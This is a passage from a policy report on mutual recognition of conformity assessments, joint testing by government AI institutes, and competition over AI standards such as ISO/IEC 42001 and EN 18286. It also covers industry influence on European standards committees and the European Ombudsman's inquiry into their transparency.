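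The annex on recreational craft also came into operation. The annex on electrical safety did not, because the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, insisted on approving laboratories through its own programme rather than accepting European designations. The two sides also had unequal interests in the annex. European law let manufacturers declare most electrical goods safe themselves, so American exporters seldom needed an outside assessor, while European exporters needed one to sell equipment for American workplaces. An agreement on AI between the EU and a country that relies on voluntary certification would be unequal in a similar way.

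The annex on medical devices never became operational either. European private bodies were supposed to review some devices for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public authority used to making such decisions itself. The two sides had to build confidence in the assessors before they could rely on each other, and they never finished doing so.

The later *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the United States and Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway has annexes only for telecommunications, electromagnetic compatibility and recreational craft, which suggests that these were the parts of the original EU–US agreement American officials still thought worth copying. By contrast, the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between Canada and the European Community*, from the same period as the original EU–US agreement, covers all six sectors.

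### Medicines and the recognition of equivalent rules

The annex on the manufacture of medicines failed at first and succeeded almost twenty years later. It was more ambitious than the telecommunications annex because each side would rely on inspections the other carried out under its own rules. An American official who accepted a French inspection of a factory in Lyon would have to believe that French law and French inspectors protected patients as well as American ones did.

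The original transition period passed without a working system because the FDA had not found all the European inspectorates equivalent. In a second attempt, from 2014, FDA staff observed European authorities as they audited one another's inspectorates, and the FDA then evaluated the inspectorates country by country. It recognised the first eight in November 2017 and all 28 by July 2019. Both sides kept the right to make their own inspections.

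This is encouraging for AI, but only up to a point. American and European inspectors broadly agreed on what a well-run medicines factory looked like, and either could inspect one with a checklist. They did not have to agree on how much discrimination an employer may tolerate, as auditors of AI hiring systems might.

European data protection is a closer parallel, because it concerns rights. The EU can declare that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send data there freely. It did so for South Korea in 2021. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down two similar decisions for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. A court could also strike down a finding that foreign AI rules are equivalent, if people in Europe persuaded it that the rules did not protect their rights. Companies would then lose access to the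 market even though neither their products nor the foreign rules had changed.

Agreements in aviation, shipping and finance offer other models for relying on a foreign state's checks.

### Security products, electrical goods and medical devices

Some recognition schemes cover a single kind of product or audit. The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, give laboratories a method for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. About thirty countries belong to the recognition arrangement, some of which only accept certificates. Those that issue them let experts from other members examine how they supervise an evaluation from beginning to end.

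The Common Criteria have seven levels of assurance. Members accepted certificates up to level 4 until 2014, when they limited general recognition to level 2 because they wanted results that were easier to reproduce and compare. They can recognise more demanding evaluations if the product meets detailed requirements that experts from several countries have written for that type of product. Agreement on a general method was evidently not enough to give members confidence in the harder evaluations. Members may also refuse a certificate if they need the product to protect classified information.

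China has adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard but does not belong to the arrangement under which members recognize each other's certificates. It could likewise test frontier models to the same standards as other countries without accepting their results. Evidence from tests of whether a model can break into computer networks would be especially hard to share, since it could expose weaknesses in real systems or show how to attack them.

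China takes part in the IECEE scheme for electrical goods, which the IEC runs. More than fifty countries belong, including the United States and many EU members. A manufacturer has a kettle tested once against an international safety standard and receives a test certificate and report. It takes these to certification bodies in other countries, which can issue their own marks without repeating all the tests. Each country declares where its rules differ from the standard, for example for a different voltage or plug, and its certification body checks those points.

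The scheme works because the disagreements are few and easy to describe. An electric shock is equally dangerous in every country, and voltmeters give much the same reading everywhere. AI laboratories could also issue a common report with a list of national differences, but that list might include the protected groups, the sensitive topics and the limits on bias, which would leave the common report of little use. In November 2026 Global ACI (2026) signed a new cooperation agreement with the IEC, so they at least have a channel for discussing such schemes.

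The Medical Device Single Audit Program is probably the most useful model for AI management systems. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run it together. An approved auditing organisation examines a manufacturer's quality management system against ISO 13485, the international standard for medical devices, and adds questions about each country's law. It grades any nonconformities on a shared scale and makes its report available to the participating regulators.

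Each regulator decides how to use the report. Canada requires manufacturers of most medical devices to take part. The FDA accepts the audit in place of its own routine inspections, but can still inspect a factory if it suspects a problem. No regulator has to approve a device because another has, so the regulators can share an audit without first resolving all their differences about medical devices.

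The regulators also assess the auditing organisations and watch some audits in person. This gives them better grounds for trust than an accreditation certificate alone. A conflict of interest remains, because the manufacturer still chooses and pays its auditor. China is not a member, and the EU has taken part only as an observer.

A similar audit for AI could examine the Seoul company's management system once, using ISO/IEC 42001 as the core. Auditors would add questions about Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, South Korea's rules on high-impact AI, and whatever the other participants required. A regulator in Singapore could read the section on complaints and ignore the one on European registration. The participants would still have to arrange their own tests of whether the AI system treated applicants fairly.

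### Joint testing by government institutes

Governments have also begun to compare tests of the models themselves. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network, which does not include China, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

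For the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. They examined its academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a given text without inventing facts, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in method affected the results. The institutes had to settle details that a written standard might easily leave out, such as the exact instructions given to the model and the settings used to run it.

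Members published the results of a second exercise in 2025. It covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Mandarin, and tested whether two models would reveal private information or help with crimes, among other harms. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Automated graders also needed human checking, because a model judging answers in many languages could misread them. A third exercise tested agents, which can use tools and take actions. Members had to compare the steps an agent took as well as its final answer, because an agent can leak a password while carrying out a task and still give a harmless final answer.

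Suppose two laboratories each give the same model 1,000 dangerous requests. One reports that the model refused 80 per cent, and the other reports 87 per cent. If both drew their requests at random from the same collection, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points. The rest of the gap must come from how they ran or graded the tests. A government that set its threshold at 85 per cent would approve the model on one laboratory's evidence and reject it on the other's.

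Laboratories that test physical samples find such problems through proficiency testing. An organiser sends each laboratory the same sample, for instance water with a known amount of lead, and compares their results. Accreditation bodies already recognise organisations that provide this service, which is one of the eleven kinds of work covered by Global ACI's arrangement. For AI, the organiser could send every laboratory an identical copy of a model with several known faults. A fixed copy would be better than access through an online service, because a developer could update the online model between one laboratory's tests and the next.

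So far, joint testing has been research. It doesn't produce certificates, and no member has to accept another's conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. But it gives members experience of where assessors disagree and why, which the successful recognition schemes needed.

Its membership limits how far that experience can spread. If Chinese laboratories do not take part, nobody will learn whether they and their foreign counterparts would find the same faults in the same model. Qiao and colleagues find that gaps in how countries govern frontier AI are particularly evident in cross-border information exchange and exercises. They also propose coordinated verification, which would let others check whether safety commitments have been carried out and track them over time. The two sides could start modestly by testing a downloadable model with planted faults, since neither would have to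 reveal its best models or accept the other's rules.

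## Competition between states and standards bodies

Countries could recognise one another's certificates more easily if they all used the same standard. Most governments say they want common standards, but each would prefer that the others adopt its own.

### What a state gains when others adopt its standard

Suppose South Korea and the European Union have different rules for logging the decisions of hiring systems. If the Korean rule becomes the international standard, a South Korean company can keep its software, while its European competitors have to rewrite theirs. Such adjustment costs can prevent agreement. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, give the example of electrical plugs, which differ even between countries that use the same voltage. A common plug would help trade and make some countries' sockets safer, but many countries would have to replace every outlet.

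AI companies can still change their procedures fairly cheaply, because few have built much around any one standard. Switching will cost more as they train staff and write software for a particular standard, so a state has good reason to promote its own early.

A second gain is earlier entry to foreign markets. If a new standard describes what Korean companies already do, they can start selling while their competitors spend nine months adapting. States can also use national standards to keep foreign products out. Büthe and Mattli describe a Japanese safety standard for skis, adopted in 1986 at the request of Japanese ski makers. The stated reason for it was that Japanese snow was different, and no foreign manufacturer met it.

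Patents can bring in money too. If companies can't follow a standard without using a patented technique, the patent's owner can charge them for it. A fee of five cents per device on 200 million devices a year would earn $10 million annually. This could matter for AI if a standard specified how to watermark images, for example. It probably didn't matter for ISO/IEC 42001. When ISO and IEC published it, they had received no notice of any patent that companies might need to use to follow it, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*.

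Finally, a government can rely on a standard more easily if the standard fits the country's law. A European regulator wants a standard that deals with fundamental rights, and a Chinese regulator wants one that deals with political content. Such disagreements are hard to settle with money, because a regulator that accepts a standard that doesn't fit its country's law may be unable to enforce that law.

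### A game with two standards

A simple game shows why two countries may fail to agree on a standard even if both would benefit from agreeing. Country 1 prefers standard A and country 2 prefers standard B. The first number in each cell is country 1's payoff, and the second is country 2's.

| | Country 2 adopts A | Country 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 adopts A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Country 1 adopts B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

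Each country would rather adopt the other's standard than have two incompatible ones. If both adopt standard A, neither can gain by switching alone, and the same is true of standard B. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the countries will reach.

Suppose they have to choose without consulting each other. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each country chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between A and B. If country 2 adopts A with probability *q*, country 1 can expect 3*q* from adopting A and 2(1 − *q*) from adopting B. These are equal when *q* = 0.4. By the same reasoning, country 1 adopts A with probability 0.6. The chance that they match is

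0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Each country can expect a payoff of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by agreeing to the other's standard. If they tossed a coin beforehand and both adopted the winner's standard, each could expect 2.5. Governments don't choose standards at random, but the calculation shows how much they can gain from a committee where they can agree on a standard before either commits to its own.

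Suppose mutual recognition lets each country keep its own standard and accept the other's certificates, for a payoff of 2.6 each. Country 1 now does better with A whatever country 2 does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if country 2 adopts A, and 2.6 instead of 2 if country 2 adopts B. Country 2 does better with B for the same reason. For any recognition payoff *r* between 2 and 3, the only equilibrium is for each country to keep its own standard.

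This is not always the best result, because a common standard gives the two countries 5 in total, while recognition gives them 2*r*. If *r* is 2.2, they get only 4.4, but neither will give up its own standard. If *r* is below 2, each would again rather adopt the other's standard than keep its own, and the two original equilibria return. Recognition for AI may well be worth this little at present, because the parts of an assessment that governments could most easily share are also the cheapest.

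### Power and organisation

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that international cooperation can benefit every state and still give the most powerful states the larger share of the gains. To represent this in the game, suppose country 1 has a home market so large that it gets 2.5 even when the standards differ. Country 1 will then adopt A whatever country 2 does, and country 2 has to follow and accept 2.

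Büthe and Mattli doubt that power explains what happens inside ISO and IEC. The United States and Europe are about equally powerful in trade, so on Krasner's view their companies should be about equally happy with international standards. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and received 1,385 responses. Ninety-three per cent of the European companies thought standards should be developed "first and foremost" at the international level, compared with 52 per cent of the American ones. American companies also reported more often that the first proposal for an ISO or IEC standard differed from what they already did.

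Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how countries organise their standards work. A European country usually has one national standards body, which tells companies about new proposals and works out a single national position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which often share information only with their paying members. American companies therefore tend to hear about proposals later, and their delegates find it harder to speak for the whole country.

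Participants who join late have less influence because an international committee decides the scope of a standard first and the details afterwards. It returns to an earlier stage only if members reject the draft outright. In the survey, companies on both sides of the Atlantic rated early involvement as the most important reason they succeeded in changing a draft.

The survey is about 25 years old, covered industries such as chemicals and steel rather than software, and left out China. But its main finding is still plausible, and both explanations can be right. Good organisation helps a country get its preferred text into an international standard, while a large market lets it reject the standard if it dislikes the result. The European Union could decide that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough because companies would still want to sell AI in Europe.

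### How the main bodies decide

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, is part of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. JTC 1 has 35 participating national bodies and 65 observers, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology*. Each country has one vote, though companies supply many of the experts.

A draft international standard needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO (2026). If 35 vote, 27 must approve it, and nine can block it. No single country can force a standard through or stop it at this stage. Before the vote, committees look for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition. Büthe and Mattli report that committees can overrule objections that have no technical justification. This makes it harder for a government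 to block a standard for purely political reasons, but it also gives delegates who disagree about values a reason to present their objections as technical.

ISO and IEC have tried to speed up their work through a common rulebook, which came into force on 5 October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *2026 Q2 Newsletter*, 2026). It shortens the vote on new projects from 12 weeks to 8 and requires projects to reach the approval stage within 36 months, according to *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing from the Japanese Standards Association. Three years is still a long time in AI, and a committee that started work in December 2023 could have taken until December 2026 to reach that stage.

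The European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 has a Danish secretariat. National bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the draft of EN 18286. Seventeen partner organisations, including trade unions and the consumer body ANEC, could also comment, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Because members of CEN and CENELEC have to adopt European standards as national ones, Britain's standards body has to publish EN 18286 even though the AI Act is not British law.

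The other main bodies work differently. IEEE lets individuals or organisations vote, depending on the project. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, so its members are governments, but companies can join the technical work. The US agency NIST writes its own guidance after public consultation, without a vote. In China, experts on national committees draft the standards, but the government approves each project and the finished text.

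| Body | Who decides | What a text needs | Example of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National bodies, one vote each | 75 per cent of votes cast | Up to 36 months to reach the approval stage |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries | A weighted majority | 21 months from project approval to adoption for EN 18286 |
| IEEE | A voting group of individuals or organisations | 75 per cent approval, with 75 per cent of ballots returned | Permission for a project lasts up to four years |
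| ITU | Governments, with companies in technical groups | Usually consensus | About two months for final approval of many technical texts |
| NIST | The agency | No vote | 18 months for its AI risk management framework |
| China's national committees | Committee experts, then the government | State approval | 20 months from the TC260-003 document on chatbots to a national standard in force |

The times in the last column measure different things, so they don't show which body is fastest. NIST can move quickly because it doesn't need other countries' consent, but that also gives those countries less reason to treat its work as their own.

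### Why the EU did not settle for ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, when European committees still had most of their AI standards to write. The European Commission says it prefers to use international standards where they fit, and an agreement between CEN and ISO lets European bodies adopt them whole. Accepting ISO/IEC 42001 could have saved the European Union time, but the Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system required by the AI Act.

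*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the objection to international AI standards. They tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. They also focus on the organisation rather than on products, which the Act regulates.

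The definitions of risk and quality show the difference. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI. Under that standard, the Seoul company might decide that bias against women is mainly a threat to its reputation, and a small one. EN 18286 defines quality as meeting the legal requirements, including those on fundamental rights, so the company can't treat compliance as one business objective among many.

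The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of each AI system's impact. A company that considered only its own interests would not be following the standard properly. A more practical objection is that the standard lets a company leave out controls in Annex A if it gives reasons. Smith points out that a harmonised standard can't leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to pick from a list.

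Writing a separate standard also gave the Commission more control. The Commission set out what EN 18286 had to cover, and its officials attended JTC 21's meetings to check that the drafts fitted the Act. In SC 42, according to ISO, the Commission is one of more than twenty outside organisations with liaison status, alongside the OECD, UNESCO and Consumers International. EU countries can vote in SC 42, but so can countries with no interest in making the standard fit European law.

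In November 2025, JTC 21 also submitted the unchanged text of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard. Companies may therefore eventually have two European standards for managing AI, but only EN 18286 gives them a legal advantage under Article 17.

### What a company certified to one standard must add for the other

*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the two standards. It is a presentation for customers of BSI, which has an interest in selling services for both. The table combines this comparison with the published text of ISO/IEC 42001 and the 2025 draft of EN 18286.

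| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk systems |
| What it covers | How the organisation manages AI | How the provider keeps each AI system in line with the AI Act |
| Data management | Controls that the company can select | Required procedures |
| After sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system |
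| Serious incidents | No specific duty to report to regulators | Procedures for reporting them |

Naderi and colleagues find a high degree of overlap in scope, documents, management responsibilities, planning, staff support and improvement. A Seoul company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already has people in charge of AI, a way of controlling documents and a procedure for correcting mistakes, and it can keep all of these.

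To follow EN 18286, the company must add evidence about the CV-screening system itself. It needs a strategy for complying with the EU AI Act, including how it will assess conformity and handle modifications. It must turn the law into specific requirements for this system, then check at set points that the system meets them. It also needs a technical file, instructions for employers, a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and procedures for managing data, contacting regulators and reporting serious incidents.

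EN 18286 would partly address the earlier problem of a manager who approved a biased release because the company's procedure contained no limit. The standard requires the company to connect its tests to legal requirements, so a procedure in which no result could stop a release would be harder to justify. But it sets no limit for bias in hiring, so the company would still have to find a suitable one elsewhere.

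A company that starts with EN 18286 has less to add, but its procedures may cover only the AI systems it sells. To get a company-wide ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it would also have to manage the AI its staff use, such as a chatbot that answers customers' questions. It would need an AI policy and objectives, risk and impact assessments in the form ISO/IEC 42001 requires, internal audits, and a statement of applicability for the Annex A controls. It would then have to hire a certification body, which the AI Act doesn't require for the CV-screening system.

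EN 18286 is less useful outside its legal setting. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47 per cent of its clauses at a provider with no high-risk systems, and another 37 per cent after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16 per cent, including those on legal compliance strategy and monitoring after sale, would lose most of their meaning. A company that sells only in Korea therefore has little reason to choose EN 18286 over ISO/IEC 42001.

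### American, Chinese and European strategies

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for the United States to use its position in international standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. It objects to burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition. It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary AI risk management framework, which suggests that a change of government can change what counts as a risk even in a voluntary technical document.

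NIST has also tried to get American ideas into committees earlier. Under a pilot project that began in 2025, it collects comments on a rough "zero draft" and then offers the text to a standards body. This could help with the weakness Büthe and Mattli identified, because American companies can agree on a starting point before international negotiations begin.

China's strategy gives the state a larger role. In 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued an outline that presents standards as a tool for governing and for improving competitiveness, according to *Recent Chinas Standardization Development* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. In July 2025 China published a global action plan on AI governance that supports work on common standards through ISO, IEC and ITU.

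China also promotes its standards through bilateral agreements. Its standards authority reported in November 2025 that the country had signed 65 cooperation documents on standards with 48 countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links. SESEC describes how Chinese technical standards spread through projects such as the railway from Jakarta to Bandung, where they cover everything from tunnels to signals. China could promote AI standards in the same way if it supplied a city's data centres and software. The buyer might then use Chinese standards without having voted on them.

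The European Union plans to reform its standards law, partly to write standards faster and have more influence over international ones, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks views future European standardisation* (2025). KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* reports that the Commission intended to present the reform at the end of the third quarter of 2026 as part of a wider European Product Act. EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) records that, at a hearing in March, the Commission's head of standards policy called the reform a core part of the EU's plan for competitiveness.

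The EU also pays experts to take part in setting standards. Its StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European specialists in computing standards, an average of roughly €7,800 each. That would cover several trips to meetings, but not a year of an engineer's time.

The American, European and Chinese strategies all support international standards in principle. The Americans and Europeans both worry about losing influence over these standards, and each treats its own values as a reason to have more. China's standards officials speak of shared benefits but also describe international standards as a strategic tool for competitiveness. None of the three shows any sign of being content with the payoff of 2.

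### Does China dominate international committees?

American officials have worried for years about China's growing role in standards bodies. *Global rivalry over leadership in ICT standardization* cites testimony that people connected with the Chinese company Huawei hold more and more leadership posts, which could help China obtain standards that disadvantage American companies. In April 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *PRC Representation in International Organizations* listed Chinese nationals in top posts, including those at international standards bodies. The list does not show whether any of them changed a standard.

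There is good evidence that China's role has grown. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (United States Studies Centre, 2024) found that China had become the most active participant across ISO and IEC, and that its leadership positions in technical committees had grown five- to seventeenfold over a few decades. These multiples are large partly because China started from a low base. For example, a country that went from one secretariat to 17 would still have fewer than half the 36 that Germany held at IEC in 2021.

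A secretariat organises a committee's work, keeps its documents and prepares its meetings. In November 2021 China held 11 secretariats at IEC, about 6 per cent of the total, and ranked seventh, according to SESEC's *Participation in ISO*. Germany held 36, the United States 27, Japan 23, France 22, the United Kingdom 19 and Italy 14. China took part in 94 per cent of IEC's committees and subcommittees, almost the same share as Germany and Japan.

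China has gained secretariats in international standards bodies since November 2021. Its standards authority reported 26 new ones for the five-year plan ending in 2025. Even if all 26 had been at IEC and had come after November 2021, China would have had 37 there, about as many as Germany had in 2021. It would have had fewer if some were at ISO.

The growth is more striking in working groups, where experts write much of the text. Over the same period, the number of groups led by Chinese experts, known as convenors, rose by 486. That increase equals about 14 per cent of the roughly 3,560 working groups that ISO and IEC had between them in 2009. The number of groups has changed since then, and convenors have to seek consensus, but they also organise the drafting, so the 486 additional convenor posts could matter more than the 26 secretariats.

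China also submitted 880 proposals for international standards and led the writing of 532. These figures don't give a success rate, because some of the 532 may have begun as earlier proposals and some of the 880 are probably still in progress. Another official total for standards whose development China led in the same period is 1,079, roughly twice 532. The figures cover every field from car batteries to care robots, and they can't show that China dominates without comparable figures for other countries.

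The claim is weakest for AI. ANSI, the American national standards body, runs the secretariats of both SC 42 and its parent committee, JTC 1. Wael Diab chairs SC 42 until the end of 2027, and ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2025 Q4 Newsletter* (2026) names an American, Laura Lindsay, as the next chair of JTC 1. To win a vote in which all 35 of JTC 1's participating members took part, China would need 26 others to vote with it.

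China still has influence there. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that China sent 29 experts to JTC 1's November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, which more than 100 delegates attended, and promoted a new group on brain-inspired computing. Host countries usually send large delegations, so these figures probably overstate China's normal share. But China is getting involved in new subjects before other countries have settled their positions, and Büthe and Mattli's research suggests that involvement matters most at this stage.

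### Benefits and costs of competition

Competition can correct a weak standard. A worldwide committee may find it easiest to agree on a text that leaves the hard decisions to companies. If one government wants a selection ratio of at least 0.9, another is satisfied with 0.8 and a third wants no limit, all three might accept a rule that requires each company to set its own. The EU's decision to write EN 18286 produced firmer requirements for individual AI systems than those in ISO/IEC 42001. If every country had been bound to ISO/IEC 42001, that improvement would have had to wait for worldwide agreement.

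EN 18286 gained legal effect nearly three years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, and late standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Some of the delay came from disagreement within Europe. The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that committees often struggled to agree even on which new projects to start and what those projects should cover.

Companies also have to pay for two sets of checks. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) expects many of them to adopt both standards and warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors. Only part of this cost comes from repeated work. Suppose an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 takes 10 days and a voluntary audit against EN 18286, covering three AI systems, takes 16. If seven of those 16 days repeat work from the first audit, a combined audit would take 19 days instead of 26.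 The other nine days would produce new evidence about the three systems, which the people they affect may well think worthwhile.

Competition can also weaken requirements. Büthe and Mattli note that American standards bodies compete vigorously, partly because many depend on selling their standards. If companies can choose among standards, a body with a demanding standard may lose customers to a body with an easier one, much as strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones. The AI Act limits this problem in Europe because only standards the Commission has accepted carry the legal advantage. A voluntary market lacks this check unless buyers learn to tell the standards apart.

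Competition to publish standards quickly may also weaken consumer groups and trade unions, which have fewer staff than large companies and so suffer most when a committee shortens its consultations. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer body ANEC supports timely standards but warns that faster procedures must not reduce inclusiveness or transparency. Poorer countries also have fewer experts to send. If SC 42, ITU and IEEE all work on the same subject, a rich country can take part in all three, while a poor one may have to choose one without knowing whose text will prevail.

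Competition between standards is most useful where people can test the results. If two standards test for bias in different ways, a laboratory can apply both to a system with planted faults and count how many each method finds. The same experiment can't show whether a standard should define quality as satisfying customers or as protecting the rights of job applicants.

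## Company influence on standards and the market for certificates

Many of the people who write AI standards work for companies that will later have to follow them. Their knowledge is useful, but their employers have an interest in what the standards require. The same companies choose their own auditors from a growing market of certification bodies, accountants and schemes linked to insurance.

### How a company shapes a standard

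Standards committees don't pay their members, so someone else has to. If a large software vendor let an engineer spend one day a week on JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, it would cost €27,000 a year at €600 a day for 45 weeks, before travel and any fee for joining the national committee. The vendor could afford to send four engineers to different working groups. A charity that campaigns against discrimination may struggle to send one person, and StandICT's average grant of roughly €7,800 would cover less than a third of the cost.

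Members with more time can write more of the text. If a vendor's engineer brings a finished paragraph to the first meeting, anyone who wants something different has to argue for changing it, which helps explain why the companies in Büthe and Mattli's survey valued early involvement highly. The convenor of a working group also has extra influence, because they judge when the members have reached consensus.

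Companies have good reason to prefer requirements they already meet, and these often concern process. Suppose one delegate proposes that makers of CV-screening systems "evaluate bias using a documented method", and another proposes that their systems shortlist women at no less than 0.8 times the rate for comparable men. A vendor that already has a documented method would spend nothing to meet the first requirement but might have to rebuild its product to meet the second. Its engineer can oppose the 0.8 threshold without mentioning money, because experts disagree about thresholds for bias.

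Someone who reads only the finished standard can't tell whether a vague clause came from lobbying or from honest doubt. Earlier drafts and a record of who asked for each change would help, but CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with the bodies that take part.

### Who sits on the European committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, describes Europe's standards bodies for AI as "heavily skewed towards the tech industry" in *Bias baked in* (2025). The group tried to find out who the members of JTC 21 work for. According to its own summary, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), it identified 143 members. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, which together make up 55 per cent of those identified.

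Civil society accounted for 9 per cent, or about 13 people. Euronews (2025) reports that Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two, so these four companies together had about as many members as civil society.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish committee members' employers, so the group had to identify them itself and may have missed people. Members who publicise their committee work are easier to find, and they may not be typical. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, since one member who drafts a clause may matter more than four who rarely speak.

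The European Commission cites a survey with a seemingly opposite result. JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025 and found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two results may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count had called themselves independent, the corporate share would fall from 55 to 38 per cent. A consultant may work for a large AI company one month and a charity the next, so either label, "corporate" or "independent", could be misleading. The survey's results are on a platform that outsiders can't access, and the Commission gives neither the number of replies nor a definition of "independent".

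### Technical knowledge and national votes

The Commission argues that committees need people from industry to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. This argument is convincing for subjects such as logging and cybersecurity, where engineers know which methods work, but less so for rights, where measuring a difference between groups doesn't show whether the difference is lawful. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

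Defenders of the process also point out that national standards bodies, not individual experts, vote on European standards, so a company with four people on the committee has no more votes than a company with none. However, national bodies consult their own committees before they vote, and a multinational can send staff to several of these committees. The national bodies also mostly vote on whether to accept a text that others have written.

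CEN and CENELEC weakened this safeguard when they tried to speed up the delayed AI standards in October 2025. Normally, national bodies hold a formal vote on the text after a public enquiry. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the new measures allow publication straight after a favourable enquiry. Changes made after the enquiry could therefore enter the standard without a further vote. The measures also let small groups of already active experts finish the drafts, which favours members whose employers can pay for their time.

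Organisations other than companies hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps pay for such work, with average annual grants of €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC. But these grants have to cover work on standards for every subject, from toys to machinery.

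The Commission can also refuse to give a standard legal effect. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. This should catch many vague clauses, but it is less likely to catch a clear and lawful clause that suits the largest companies.

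### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint (case 1974/2025/MIK) was about how the Commission supervised them. The group wanted the Commission to publish the employers of everyone who drafts harmonised standards, the clients of consultants, and the committees' minutes and working documents. It also wanted a better balance of interests.

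The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produced. In the letter that opened the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this hard to reconcile with recent case law. In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union required the Commission to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In 2024 it ruled that the public's interest in reading finished harmonised standards, which form part of EU law, justified disclosing them.

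In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the finished standards, but said the technical content was up to CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude people who work for AI providers.

That is a good reason not to copy the whole rulebook, but not a reason to keep members' employers secret, since disclosing them wouldn't exclude anyone. Some secrecy can help members speak freely, and the committees' code of conduct restricts them from identifying one another when they use what they learn at meetings. But CEN and CENELEC could publish a list of employers without revealing what anyone had said.

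The Commission said it held no documents showing members' employers. Some of its officials can read JTC 21's files online, but the membership list there shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this view, the public should be able to obtain EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited it, but not the minutes that might show who shaped it.

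In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work. But the court had not decided whether the public interest could also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness.

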